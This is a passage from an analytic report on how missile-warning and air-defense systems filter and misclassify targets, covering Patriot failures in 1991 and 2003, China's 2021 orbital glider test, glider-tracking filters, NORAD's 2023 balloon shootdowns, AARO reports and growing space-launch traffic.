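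Orr also writes that testers had been unable to reproduce the failure. The clock error could explain that too, since a test lasting a few hours would not have shown it. Orr's account may still be partly true, because a faster missile would have been farther outside the gate. The Army said that nobody would ever know the exact cause, and Alpha Battery had no recorder running. But the clock error is documented and is enough to explain the failure, while the only source for the speed limit is one unnamed officer, reported secondhand.

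If the official explanation is right, the battery rejected a real target because its prediction was wrong, not because the target was new. Patriot crews had been firing at Scuds for more than five weeks, and the software had a description of them. But the Army had changed how it used the Patriot, and now ran it for days without a restart. Dhahran is therefore weak evidence about how warning systems treat new weapons, but it shows that a gate can exclude familiar objects as well as maneuvering ones.

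### Friendly aircraft accepted as missiles in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq twelve years later, Patriot batteries made the opposite mistake. They accepted false classifications of two friendly aircraft and shot them down, killing three people.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. The Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the computer identified such missiles partly by their flight profile. The criteria were very broad because programmers had based them on the many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent.

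A transponder that answers coded radio queries should have identified the Tornado as friendly. It gave no reply, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery could have tried a second, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

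On 2 April a Patriot killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq. Accounts differ. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), US Central Command found that two batteries and a command center all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. Because their reports seemed to confirm one another, the operators became "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile," and the command center ordered the launch.

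In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), a psychologist who studied the shootdowns for the Army, says that the missile track came from electromagnetic interference and nothing was there. By his account, the officer in charge told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the order caused one to fire. The interceptor searched for a missile with its own seeker and found the F/A-18.

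In both versions, agreement between the batteries was weak confirmation because they used the same kind of radar and software and shared their conclusions with one another. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the links for combining tracks from Patriots, radar aircraft and ships were "simply not there."

The board also drew attention to the base rate, since coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriots engaged only nine enemy missiles. Two of the 11 targets that Patriots engaged, or 18 percent, were friendly aircraft, even though Patriots shot down only about one friendly aircraft per 20,000 sorties.

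The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over the system. The Army has since trained crews to question the computer's classifications, but Hawley thinks it unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably through long periods when nothing happens. More control would not have been enough at Dhahran, because the crew had no target on the screen.

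The British inquiry thought the computer's criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. Such criteria would probably have spared the Tornado, but might also have excluded a missile Iraq had acquired in secret. The Defense Science Board also proposed repairing the identification system and giving returning aircraft safe corridors. These measures would protect friendly aircraft without narrowing the range of missiles the computer could recognize.

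## China's 2021 orbital glider test and hypersonic weapons

At Dhahran, the Patriot's gate missed a Scud because the computer put the gate in the wrong place. A hypersonic glide vehicle (HGV) can leave even a correctly placed gate because it turns in flight. A rocket carries the HGV up and releases it to glide to its target without an engine. The Congressional Research Service's *Hypersonic Weapons* (2022) distinguishes these gliders from hypersonic cruise missiles, which use air-breathing engines. Both fly at Mach 5 or faster. In July 2021, China sent a glider around the world on a rocket, combining the HGV with the Soviet idea of a fractional orbital bombardment system (FOBS).

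### The flight of 27 July 2021

Named American officials have confirmed the main facts. Admiral Charles Richard, the head of US Strategic Command, gave the most detailed account. Richard (2022), in *Statement of Charles A. Richard, Commander, United States Strategic Command*, told senators that the weapon flew 40,000 km, about the circumference of the Earth, in more than 100 minutes. No land-attack weapon had flown farther or longer. General John Hyten, the second-ranking US officer, said in CBS News' *No. 2 in U.S. military reveals new details about China's hypersonic weapons* that the missile went around the world and released a glider, which came down at a target in China. Asked whether it hit the target, he answered, "Close enough." Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin confirmed the date and called the weapon hypersonic, according to The Washington Times (2021).

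Other details come only from unnamed officials who spoke to the Financial Times, which broke the story that October. *China Tested Hypersonic Capability, U.S. Says* (Bugos, 2021) reports their claim that the glider missed its target by about two dozen miles. They also described a second hypersonic test on 13 August. In November the newspaper reported that the glider had released a projectile over the South China Sea. Bugos (2022) treats this claim cautiously in *Chinese Hypersonic Glider Said to Fire Projectile*. Marco Langbroek, who tracks military satellites, asked whether the object was a missile, a spent rocket stage or a discarded module, and the White House did not settle the question.

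China denied testing a weapon. Its foreign ministry spokesman, Zhao Lijian, described a routine trial of a reusable space vehicle. BusinessLIVE (2021) reports that he first accepted an August date for the launch, but the ministry later changed it to July. The Financial Times' sources said China had flown such a vehicle on 16 July, so Zhao could have meant a different launch from the one in the news reports. But BusinessLIVE's *China tested hypersonic weapons twice, says report* (2021) quotes a second spokesman, who said three days after Zhao that the reported test was the spacecraft trial.

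The American account is more convincing because several senior officials gave it on the record, but they have not published the tracking data. A reusable spaceplane also re-enters from orbit and glides home, so much of its flight would look like a weapon's. Laura Grego, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, asked at the time whether the landing site had a runway. An answer would help distinguish a spacecraft landing from a weapon's impact.

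The Washington Times (2022) reports that Richard later told senators the weapon had "unlimited range" and could attack from any direction. Lieutenant General Chance Saltzman of the Space Force stressed that such a weapon could stay in orbit until its owner chose to bring it down. The July flight lasted little longer than a single orbit, so it did not demonstrate a long stay. According to the U.S. Department of War, General Glen VanHerck, then NORAD's commander, testified in 2023 that hypersonic weapons made it harder for NORAD to warn of and assess an attack.

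None of these officials said what warning crews had concluded during the flight. In September 2021 Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall spoke publicly of possible "strikes from space" and mentioned the Soviet FOBS, but he later played down the idea that he had been hinting at a test. American agencies had clearly reconstructed the flight by March 2022 and may have recognized it much sooner.

### Where warning systems assume a ballistic path

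Once its rocket stops, a ballistic warhead coasts under gravity, so a computer can use its position and velocity to predict where it will land. A glider has no fixed impact point until late in its flight. Stone's paper for the Mitchell Institute (2022) compares it to the space shuttle, whose designers wanted it to be able to land 2,000 km to the side of its orbital path. A weapon with that reach on both sides could threaten a strip 4,000 km wide, nearly the width of the contiguous United States, so a crew could know it was coming without knowing which cities to warn.

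Like a FOBS, a glider stays below the radar horizon longer than a ballistic warhead, but it flies even lower, at 30 to 50 km or less. At 40 km, it comes into view only about 715 km from the radar, a distance it covers in less than two and a half minutes if it is traveling at 5 km per second.

HGVs are hard to track continuously because they combine speed and unpredictable turns with low flight, which shortens the distance at which radars can see them. This leaves gaps between radars, and a glider can turn while no radar is following it. Osborn (2026), in *PRC Research on AI-Enabled “Intercept Avoid” Technologies For Hypersonic Missiles*, suggests that the speed of HGVs makes a continuous radar track seem impossible, but speed alone cannot be the reason, because radars routinely track satellites that move faster.

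Experts disagree about how well infrared satellites can fill the gaps. The Mitchell Institute paper argues that SBIRS cannot detect or track a glider after it separates from its rocket, because the bright exhaust is gone. But air friction heats the glider, and in a 2020 modelling study, Cameron Tracy and the physicist David Wright calculated that existing infrared satellites could see a long-range glider for most of its flight.

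A hot surface radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so one that cools from 2,000 to 1,000 kelvin emits a sixteenth as much. A fast glider may therefore be visible at first and fade as it slows. The sensitivity of SBIRS is secret, so outsiders cannot settle the dispute. Even if the satellites can detect the glider, they may not locate it precisely enough to guide an interceptor.

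### A turn that leaves the gate

Suppose a radar measures a glider's position every five seconds, and its computer assumes that the glider will fly straight. Just after one measurement, the glider starts a turn at 2 g, or twice the acceleration of gravity. By the next measurement it has moved sideways from its predicted position by

½ × 19.6 m/s² × (5 s)² = 245 m

If the expected error is 50 meters, the gate test described for the Patriot gives

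d² = (245 ÷ 50)² ≈ 24

In one dimension, a gate that keeps 99 percent of the returns from a target flying straight has a limit of 6.63, so it extends 129 meters from the predicted position. The computer rejects the glider's return. If the glider keeps turning and the computer keeps predicting straight flight, the glider will be 980 meters from the predicted position at the next measurement. The computer may start a new track for the rejected returns. The crew would then see one missile disappear and an object with no recorded launch appear.

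Engineers could widen the gate. The table assumes they stretch it equally in three dimensions, that false returns are scattered evenly, and that the original gate contains 0.05 false returns on average.

| Distance to the gate's edge | Chance of accepting the turning glider's return | Average number of false returns | Chance of at least one false return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 129 m | 1% | 0.05 | 5% |
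| 245 m | 50% | 0.34 | 29% |
| 361 m | 99% | 1.1 | 67% |

The middle gate reaches the glider's actual position, but random measurement errors push half of the glider's returns outside it. The widest gate accepts nearly all of them but has 22 times the volume of the original. A false return inside the gate can pull the track away from the glider, so a wide gate can also cause the tracker to lose the target.

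More frequent measurements help without adding this clutter, because the displacement grows with the square of the time between them. The same turn moves the glider only 10 meters in one second, but about 35 km during a one-minute gap between sensors.

### Filters with several models of motion

A computer can also test several predictions at once. Henk Blom and Yaakov Bar-Shalom published a widely used method, the interacting multiple model filter, in 1988. Each model describes one kind of motion, such as straight flight, a left turn or a right turn. The filter repeats four steps:

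1. It blends the models' previous estimates, allowing for the chance that the target has changed from one kind of motion to another.
2. It uses each model to predict the next position.
3. It compares the new return with each prediction and gives more weight to the models that predicted it well.
4. It combines the models' estimates according to their weights.

In the earlier example, suppose the filter gives straight flight a weight of 0.95 and a 2 g turn in the right direction a weight of 0.05. If both predictions have the same expected error, the likelihood of a return is proportional to e^(−d²/2). A return at 245 meters has a d² of 24 under the straight model and zero under the turning model, so the new weight of the turning model is

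0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × e⁻¹²) ≈ 0.9999

A single return can change the filter's estimate almost completely. Three narrow gates, one for straight flight and one for a 2 g turn to each side, together have about three times the volume of the original gate, compared with 22 times for the single wide gate. Turns up or down would need more models.

The method fails when the target moves in a way that none of the models describes. A 4 g turn puts the glider 490 meters from the straight prediction and 245 meters from the nearest turning prediction. Its d² is 96 under the straight model and 24 under the turning model, so it falls outside all the narrow gates.

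If a wider gate admitted the return, the filter would give nearly all the weight to the 2 g turn. The weights compare only the listed models and must add up to one, so a model can receive a weight close to one even when it fits badly. Engineers can catch this by also checking the best model's d². They can add a model that allows for large, unpredictable accelerations, but it needs a large gate, which would admit the false returns again.

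Choosing good models requires some knowledge of how gliders fly. Osborn reports that operators usually program an HGV's maneuvers before launch. If the same maneuvers recur, trackers can learn them from flight tests. In 2022, researchers at Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics proposed training a neural network by trial and error to choose evasive maneuvers during flight. Earlier tests would then be less useful for predicting a glider's maneuvers. Osborn found no proof that China had put the method into a weapon and doubted that it would soon be reliable enough for one.

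### The American forecast for 2035

The Defense Intelligence Agency's *DIA releases ‘Golden Dome’ missile threat assessment* (2025) announced an unclassified forecast of the weapons that Golden Dome, a planned US missile-defense system, would have to stop. It gives these approximate totals:

| Weapon | China, 2025 | China, 2035 | Russia, 2025 | Russia, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental ballistic missiles, including FOBS | 400 | 700 | 350 | 400 |
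| FOBS alone | 0 | 60 | 0 | fewer than 12 |
| Boosted hypersonic weapons | 600 | 4,000 | 200–300 | 1,000 |
| Land-attack cruise missiles | 1,000 | 5,000 | 300–600 | 5,000 |

The hypersonic row combines HGVs with aeroballistic missiles, which follow a ballistic path with some maneuvering, so it does not show how many gliders the agency expects. Many of the weapons lack the range to reach the United States from the countries that field them. Osborn cites Pentagon range figures of 2,000 km for China's DF-17 glider and up to 8,000 km for the newer DF-27. The agency expected traditional ballistic missiles to remain the main threat to the US homeland.

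Nearly four years after its test, China still had no FOBS in service, according to the agency. If China needs repeated test flights, as the Soviet Union did, analysts should have more chances before 2035 to learn what the weapon looks like.

The forecast depends on rapid growth, some of which has yet to appear. Adams's *Statement by Director, Defense Intelligence Agency*, prepared for Congress in 2026, still puts China's intercontinental ballistic missiles at 400 as of 2025, the same number as the year before. It also says that China and Russia are aggressively pursuing hypersonic glide vehicles.

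### Satellites built to follow gliders

American experts had recognized gliders as a new class of weapon well before 2021. The National Academies' *A Threat to America's Global Vigilance, Reach, and Power* (2016) reported that China and Russia were already testing fast maneuvering weapons. The military had procedures for aircraft inside the atmosphere and ballistic missiles above it, but these weapons could move between the two regions. The Missile Defense Agency's leaders took the danger seriously, though the agency's responsibilities might not cover weapons that did not count as ballistic missiles. The committee found no formal plan for using forces against them and no "organizational sense of urgency."

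The Pentagon has since turned to satellites in low orbit. SBIRS satellites in geostationary orbit are about 36,000 km above the Earth. With the same telescope, a satellite 1,000 km from a glider would collect about 1,300 times as much of its heat as one at that height. One satellite measures the glider's direction but not its distance, so two must view it from different angles to locate it. Each low-orbit satellite sees a small area, so following a glider over a long distance also requires many satellites that can quickly pass the track from one to the next.

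The satellites have to pick out a warm glider against the warm Earth. In Scientific American's *Hypersonic Weapons Can’t Hide from New Eyes in Space*, an engineer at L3Harris, one of the manufacturers, compares this to finding one moving light bulb against a background of light bulbs. The companies have written software to suppress the background. This software is another part of a warning system that could discard an unfamiliar weapon, if the weapon moved or glowed differently from the targets the engineers expected.

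In February 2024 the United States launched two prototypes of the Hypersonic and Ballistic Tracking Space Sensor and four tracking satellites for the Space Development Agency, according to Shephard Media's *Australia looks towards space with force restructure, investment and training*. By June the prototypes had tracked a hypersonic test flight for the first time, according to *Missile Defense Agency satellites track first hypersonic launch* (Albon, 2024). This was an important step, but tracking an American test vehicle on a planned flight was easier than tracking a foreign glider with an unknown launch time and path.

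The operational network is late. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) warned in *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026) that the Space Development Agency was at risk of failing to deliver the promised capability. According to SmallSat News (2026), GAO found that the agency and its partners had not fully demonstrated timely three-dimensional tracks on the ground, which defenses against gliders need. The agency plans at least 300 to 500 satellites in low orbit, for data relay as well as tracking, at a cost of nearly $35 billion through fiscal 2029. Each satellite lasts about five years, so the agency would have to replace 60 to 100 a year.

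In September 2025, officials expected to launch the first of 28 operational tracking satellites in early 2026, according to Spaceflight Now's *New U.S. military satellite constellation takes shape with first launch*. By mid-2026, OutRocket's unofficial listing, *SDA Tranche 1 Tracking Layer A*, put one of these launches in the first half of 2027. The companion satellites that relay data were further along, with 63 in orbit by July 2026, but Space Daily's *On July 16, 2026, a Falcon 9 carried 21 more satellites* (2026) describes the laser links between them as unproven. The Space Development Agency ordered another 36 tracking and missile-defense satellites that month, according to Aviation Week's *SDA Taps L3Harris, Sierra Space For Additional Tracking Layer Sats*.

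### The launch is still visible

Some experts doubt that gliders require a new satellite network. A long-range HGV needs a large rocket to launch it, and existing infrared satellites can detect the rocket's exhaust. Scientific American reports that the Pentagon can see the launch but loses sight of the glider until late in its flight. David Wright told the magazine that well-placed ground sensors, including radars on ships, could provide much of what was expected from the new satellites. He accepted that the military would like to follow gliders continuously but was not convinced it needed to.

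Wright's argument is strong for the first alert, because a rocket's exhaust still looks familiar when it carries a glider. In Turner's model, the chance of detecting the attack would hardly change. The glider causes problems later, when the computer predicts an impact point, matches radar returns to the launch and maintains the track.

How much this matters depends on what the recipients need to do. A launch report may be enough to put forces on alert, but not to guide an interceptor or warn a particular city to take shelter. It may also be insufficient for strategic warning if the glider's turns keep radar from confirming the report.

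The argument is weaker for hypersonic cruise missiles launched from bombers, which do not need a large rocket. It is also incomplete for orbital gliders, because a crew could mistake the launch for a satellite launch, as with the Soviet FOBS. China made 93 space launches in 2025, according to Adams, or about one every four days.

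## NORAD's radar filters and the objects of February 2023

In early 2023 NORAD had trouble with slow objects that drifted on the wind. Its commander, General Glen VanHerck, admitted that its radars had missed four Chinese balloons in earlier years. After NORAD changed the radars' settings, American fighters shot down three objects in three days, all probably harmless.

### Why radars filter out slow objects

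An air-defense radar receives echoes from hills, waves, rain and birds as well as from aircraft. Most of these things move slowly or not at all, so a filter based on speed removes many of them cheaply. A radar can measure how fast an object is approaching or receding from the change in its echo's frequency, known as the Doppler shift:

shift = 2 × speed ÷ wavelength

At a wavelength of 23 centimeters, common in long-range surveillance radar, an airliner approaching at 250 meters per second shifts the echo's frequency by about 2,200 hertz. A balloon approaching on a wind of 20 meters per second shifts it by about 170 hertz, as does a goose flying toward the radar at that speed. If the wind carries the balloon across the beam, the shift is almost zero, like that of a hillside.

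In a briefing on 12 February, VanHerck called the cutoffs "velocity gates" (Pentagon, *Melissa Dalton Assistant Secretary of Defense for Homeland Defense and Hemispheric Affairs*, 2023). They select objects by speed, whereas the Patriot's gate selected echoes near a predicted position. He said that a radar showing everything from a standstill up to a speed of, for example, 100 would show "a lot more information," and that operators could also filter by altitude. He did not give the real settings or explain whether the gates use the Doppler shift or a speed calculated from successive positions.

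Small objects are hard to detect even without a filter. The strength of an echo falls with the fourth power of distance, so an object that reflects a ten-thousandth as much as a bomber is detectable only a tenth as far away. A radar that can detect the bomber at 400 km can detect the small object only within 40 km, whatever the filter's speed setting.

Lieutenant General Alain Pelletier, NORAD's deputy commander, told Canadian members of parliament that NORAD had tuned its sensors to detect long-range aircraft and cruise missiles, according to openparliament.ca. The filter removed clutter with almost no drawback for detecting those targets, but it also rejected balloons.

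### The balloons that NORAD learned about later

The balloon that made the news in 2023 was about 200 feet tall and carried equipment the size of a small airliner. VanHerck gave its timeline in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Northern Command* (2023). Intelligence agencies told him about it on 27 January, and his radars detected it the next day near St. Matthew Island, Alaska. It crossed Alaska, Canada and the continental United States before a fighter shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February.

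Two days later, reporters asked VanHerck about four earlier balloons that had approached or crossed the United States, three during Donald Trump's first term and one early in Joe Biden's. "We did not detect those threats," he said, calling this a "domain awareness gap" (Pentagon, *Gen. Glen VanHerck, Commander, North American Aerospace Defense Command*, 2023). Intelligence agencies had identified the balloons afterwards by other means and told NORAD.

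The public evidence does not show whether a filter removed those four balloons or they passed where no radar could detect them. VanHerck's remarks about velocity gates suggest a filter. But NORAD's radars found the January balloon before he decided to change the gates, so the old settings did not hide a large balloon from crews who knew where to look. He also said NORAD "went back" and reconstructed earlier balloon flights. If NORAD did this with stored radar data, the sensors had recorded the balloons and someone or something had discarded them, but if it used only intelligence reports, the radars may never have received an echo.

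Part of the failure was in communication between organizations. Biden administration officials had briefed Congress on the Chinese balloon program in August 2022, and a reporter asked VanHerck why NORAD had not changed the gates then. He replied that NORAD had not seen a need. Melissa Dalton, the assistant defense secretary who appeared with him, explained that the briefings had gone through intelligence channels and that analysts had understood much of the information only in retrospect. The Heritage Foundation (2024), a conservative think tank, goes further, saying that American agencies had known of the program for years and had tracked the January balloon from its launch by intercepting its satellite communications. VanHerck's testimony confirms only the warning of 27 January. Even that one day's notice let him plan an interception before his radars had detected anything.

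### Three objects in three days

After the January balloon, NORAD loosened its radar filters to admit objects that were slower and reflected less radar energy. Pelletier acknowledged that this would bring more false contacts, possibly including birds and windblown dust. He also thought the change was probably why NORAD detected the next objects.

The February 2023 detections are the best evidence that filtering had hidden objects, because the same radars found more once their settings changed. Biden said on 16 February that there was no sign of a sudden increase in the number of objects in the sky. The comparison is imperfect because crews were also watching more closely, which VanHerck gave as a second reason for the detections.

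The first object appeared on ground radar on 9 February, according to the Pentagon, and an American fighter shot it down off northern Alaska the next day. Another fighter destroyed the second over Canada's Yukon Territory on 11 February.

NORAD nearly lost the third object. That afternoon, its radars picked up a contact about 70 miles north of the border with Montana. F-15s arrived to look for it two hours and twenty minutes later, close to nightfall and without a data link to receive the ground radars' information. The pilots found nothing, the radar operators lost the track, and NORAD called the contact an anomaly. Fighters had chased unexplained contacts for years, and VanHerck said that NORAD had sometimes attributed these to birds or weather. Several hours later, an intermittent contact appeared farther east, heading toward Wisconsin, and on 12 February F-16s shot the object down over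 Lake Huron. VanHerck thought it was probably the same object that the radars had detected north of Montana. If so, NORAD had briefly treated a real object as a possible glitch because a visual search at dusk had failed.

The interception required F-15s, F-16s, two Canadian fighters, three refueling tankers and a radar aircraft. The first missile missed and fell into the lake, according to MiGFlug's *Pentagon Finally Releases F-16 Cockpit Footage of Lake Huron UAP Shootdown* (2026), so shooting down the three objects took four missiles. At a little over $400,000 each, the missiles alone cost more than $1.6 million. Fortune (2023) reported that Pentagon officials believed the run of shootdowns had no peacetime precedent.

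NORAD never reported an attack, so it did not raise a false alarm in the strict sense. VanHerck judged that none of the objects was a military threat. He had authority to shoot only in response to hostile acts, such as firing a missile, or hostile intent, such as maneuvering into position to attack, so the decision to shoot went to the president. Dalton said the objects flew at heights where they might endanger airliners and had passed near sensitive military sites.

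As one reporter pointed out, the government had let a balloon it knew to be Chinese cross the country, then quickly destroyed three objects it could not identify. Dalton's explanation was reasonable but incomplete. The Chinese balloon flew above airline traffic, and its heavy payload could have killed someone on the ground. But the government had started detecting a new class of object before it had a settled way to tell which ones were harmless. Biden promised an inventory of unmanned objects in American airspace only after the third shootdown.

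### What the fighters probably hit

In the same speech, Biden said intelligence agencies thought the objects were most likely balloons belonging to companies, hobbyists or researchers. Later evidence supports this, though no government has publicly named an owner.

| Object | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| Off northern Alaska, 10 February | Little public evidence beyond officials' general statements that the objects were balloons |
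| Yukon, 11 February | A Canadian air force report raised the possibility of a "pico" balloon, a small type that radio hobbyists launch |
| Lake Huron, 12 February | The same report suggested a weather balloon launched by the US National Weather Service in Michigan |

TWZ's *Details About Search For Mystery Object Shot Down Over Lake Huron Disclosed* describes debris found on the lake's shore, including a module from a company that sells weather equipment. Canadian police found no security concern but were unsure that the debris came from the shootdown. The Pentagon released an infrared video of the Lake Huron shootdown in May 2026. Trevithick (2026), in *We Finally See The Mysterious Object Shot Down By F-16s Over Lake Huron*, describes a roughly spherical object with a line hanging below it, which bursts as a balloon would. Trevithick also reports that Sean Kirkpatrick, who had led the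 Pentagon's office for unexplained sightings, told an audience in April 2026 that all three objects were balloons. A Canadian general was less definite about one of the northern objects, describing a white balloon belonging to "either research or a state actor."

In the Yukon case, a hobby club's public position reports may have been an easy way to check. The Illinois club reported that its balloon had last transmitted its position near Alaska on 10 February and was due over the Yukon the next day. Such pico balloons cost from about $12 to $180. VanHerck told senators that the Federal Aviation Administration had not been tracking any of the three objects, and that he believed only objects over four pounds had to carry an identification device. A pico balloon weighs far less, so its absence from the aviation system was not a sign of evasion.

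### What happens to unexplained reports

At a Senate Armed Services Committee (2023) hearing that April on the All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office (AARO), the opening speaker acknowledged that wider filters could overload analysts working in real time, but argued that the military could not keep ignoring the data. AARO, which the Pentagon established in 2022, investigates "unidentified anomalous phenomena," the official term for UFOs.

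Its latest annual figures, which the Pentagon released in July 2026, according to DefenseScoop (2026), run to the end of May 2025. AARO's *Fiscal Year 2025 Consolidated Annual Report on Unidentified Anomalous Phenomena* accounts for 319 new reports as follows:

| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Resolved as ordinary objects, such as balloons, birds, satellites and drones | 114 |
| Moved to an "active archive" because the data were insufficient | 191 |
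| Referred for further analysis | 9 |
| Awaiting approval for closure as satellite reflections | 3 |
| Merged with another report of the same event | 2 |

AARO is keeping the 191 cases open despite the lack of data, in case better information or methods become available. Keeping older cases open can help, as AARO also resolved 256 reports from previous years. A new three-dimensional modelling tool helped analysts attribute 238 old and new reports to sunlight flaring off satellites. The year before, AARO had received 757 reports and resolved 118 cases (AARO, 2024). At the end of May 2025, it held 1,870 reports, including resolved cases.

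None of the resolved cases pointed to a foreign technological breakthrough. This is less reassuring about the archive than about those cases, because reports with good data on familiar objects are the easiest to resolve. A new weapon would have no ordinary match and might stay unexplained for longer. Unexplained reports are not good evidence of a weapon either, since most lack the measurements to show what the object was doing. In one case still under investigation, Navy crews off Virginia reported about 100 objects in the air and two craft on the water, probably uncrewed.

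AARO also cannot recover what a radar filter has deleted, because it relies on people noticing objects and reporting them. Of its 44 new reports about objects in space, 42 came from civilian pilots and two from ground-based military sensors. None came from a sensor in space, so they are almost no help in judging what missile-warning satellites discard.

Nuclear authorities separately sent AARO 50 reports of small drones near American nuclear infrastructure, weapons and launch sites, up from 18 the year before. They classed none of them as anomalous phenomena. The observers could recognize a drone without knowing who was flying it or why.

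### Drones at the Russian bomber bases

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine used small drones to attack part of Russia's nuclear forces. Its security service had hidden 117 drones in wooden cabins on trucks and sent the trucks deep into Russia. When the trucks were near air bases, operators opened the cabin roofs by remote control and flew the drones at parked aircraft, including Tu-95 bombers, which can carry nuclear cruise missiles. One of the bases, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 km from Ukraine. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that about 20 were hit, of which perhaps ten were destroyed.

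Missile-warning sensors had little chance of detecting this attack. The drones produced no rocket plume, followed no ballistic path, and flew for only a few minutes at low altitude. Yet Russia treats the target as strategic. Its published nuclear policy allows a nuclear response to attacks on critical sites if their loss would disrupt its nuclear forces. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, but the attack shows that a country can lose part of its nuclear force without receiving any of the signals its strategic warning system was built to detect.

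Both armies were already using small drones every day, and one that was probably launched inside Russia had apparently destroyed a bomber at Soltsy air base in August 2023. The attack was new in its scale and in its use of trucks to bring the drones within range of several distant bases at once.

The evidence here suggests missing coverage more than filtering. Russia has not published what the radars at its bases recorded, so a filter may have removed some echoes in the last minutes. But even without filtering, the long-range radars could have failed to give useful warning, because the drones had traveled most of the way by road.

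## Rising launch rates, satellite constellations and new sensors

Warning crews and their software learn what is harmless from the rockets, satellites and debris they observe every day. This traffic has changed greatly since the 1990s, so the data now differ from the data engineers used to build the systems, a change called distribution shift. The sensors have changed too.

### What has grown and what has not

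Orbital launches became rarer as the Cold War ended. The yearly rows of *World Record of Space Launches Successful in Attaining Earth Orbit or Beyond*, a US government table, total 116 successes in 1990 and 72 in 1996. Orbital Radar's *Orbital Launches in 1995* lists 80 launches, and The Space Report's *2020 in Launches* counts 114 attempts. Launches rose steeply after that, and much of the increase came from SpaceX, which flew 61 orbital missions in 2022 and 165 in 2025, according to Universe Magazine's *Confirmation of space trends*.

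The astronomer Jonathan McDowell keeps the best-known public catalogue of space launches. Jonathan's Space Pages' *Satellite statistics* lists a record 329 orbital launch attempts in 2025, of which 321 reached orbit. The rise may have paused in 2026. By 14 November, the draft launch list in McDowell's newsletter, Jonathan's Space Report (2026), had reached 258 launches, excluding failed attempts. At that pace, 2026 would end with about 296 on the same count.

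The number of satellites has grown faster than the number of launches because one rocket can carry dozens. In the late 2010s, McDowell's *The Globalization of Space* counted just over 2,000 active satellites. On 26 November 2026, Jonathan's Space Pages counted 17,316, of which 11,177 belonged to Starlink, SpaceX's internet constellation. The European Space Agency (ESA 2026) reports that 1,200 intact objects re-entered the atmosphere in 2025.

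| Figure | Count | Part of the warning system most affected |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to reach orbit | 80 in 1995, 114 in 2020, 329 in 2025 | Infrared launch detection |
| Known suborbital launches, including missile tests | 1,123 in 1970, 268 so far in 2026 | Infrared launch detection |
| Active satellites | Just over 2,000 in the late 2010s, 17,316 in November 2026 | Ground radars |
| Intact objects re-entering | 1,200 in 2025, or about three a day | Re-entry warning, mainly by radar |

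For infrared satellites, the increase in orbital launches is smaller than it sounds. Even in 2025 there was less than one orbital launch a day, while Hayes reports six to 20 missiles in an uneventful shift at Buckley. Jonathan's Space Pages lists far more suborbital flights for 1970 than for recent years, although its recent count probably omits many short-range missiles fired in wars. Orbital launches matter more because they resemble an attack on a homeland more closely than battlefield missiles do. The rocket is often as large as a long-range missile, burns for minutes and climbs out of the atmosphere.

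Radars detect the same satellites repeatedly, because an object in low orbit circles the Earth about 15 times a day. SI 534-16 makes missile warning the primary mission of the radars at Cape Cod and in Alaska, and satellite tracking a secondary one. A catalogue of known orbits helps a radar's computer distinguish satellites from missiles. But new satellites are missing from the catalogue at first, and a satellite that fires its thrusters moves away from its listed path. In the lower part of low orbit, about 13,000 of the 15,187 catalogued objects are active satellites that can maneuver.

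Re-entry times are hard to predict precisely. Aerospace Corporation's *Reentries* predicted one satellite's fall in June 2026 to within 26 hours either way. The satellite could have circled the Earth about 35 times in that window, so a radar crew could not know from the prediction when to expect it. Forecasts improve in the last hours, but there will be more objects to forecast. Starlink satellites last about five years, according to TechSpot (2026), so replacing a constellation of the present size would bring down about 2,200 a year.

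### New rockets, new sites and returning boosters

Jonathan's Space Report lists 36 numbered launches between 26 September and 14 November 2026, by 18 types of rocket from 15 sites. One apparently lifted off from a sea platform near Rizhao, on China's east coast. Orbital Radar's *Orbital Launches in 1994* lists 49 launches from only ten sites between 20 July and the end of that year. Crews judge a launch partly by its location, but a sea platform can move, and it launches satellites from waters where a submarine might fire a missile.

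Some new rockets, including SpaceX's Starship and China's Zhuque-2E, burn methane, which leaves less soot than the kerosene in a Falcon 9. Hot soot glows strongly in the infrared, so burning methane causes covariate shift for software that identifies rockets by brightness.

Boosters that return to land are closer to a new kind of object. They restart their engines to slow down, so a single launch can produce several hot sources, some of them descending. On 30 August 2026, a Falcon Heavy launched a NASA telescope, and its two side boosters landed at Cape Canaveral while the center booster fell into the Atlantic, according to Jonathan's Space Report.

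Operators also bring more rocket stages down from orbit on purpose. ESA reports that controlled re-entries of these stages rose from 10 percent to over 65 percent in a decade. A stage leaves orbit by firing its engine against its direction of travel, as a fractional orbital bombardment system (FOBS) does to begin its attack. Some stages come down before surveillance systems have detected them repeatedly, and ESA adds these to its records based on the rocket's design.

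The size and timing of the burn can still distinguish a returning spacecraft from a FOBS weapon. In November 2026 a Starship slowed by 50 meters per second and landed in Texas 57 minutes later. From an orbit about 270 km up, such a burn lowers the far side of the orbit by roughly 170 km, so the ship descends gradually over a large part of the globe. The FOBS McNamara described would fire its engine three minutes from the target and would have to brake much harder.

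Methane engines, sea platforms and returning boosters could plausibly cause false missile warnings, but no public record connects them to one. Re-entry has caused at least one false report, when the Mount Hebo radar detected a falling rocket body in 1979. Another documented incident involved a research rocket, and a third involved a satellite launch.

### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

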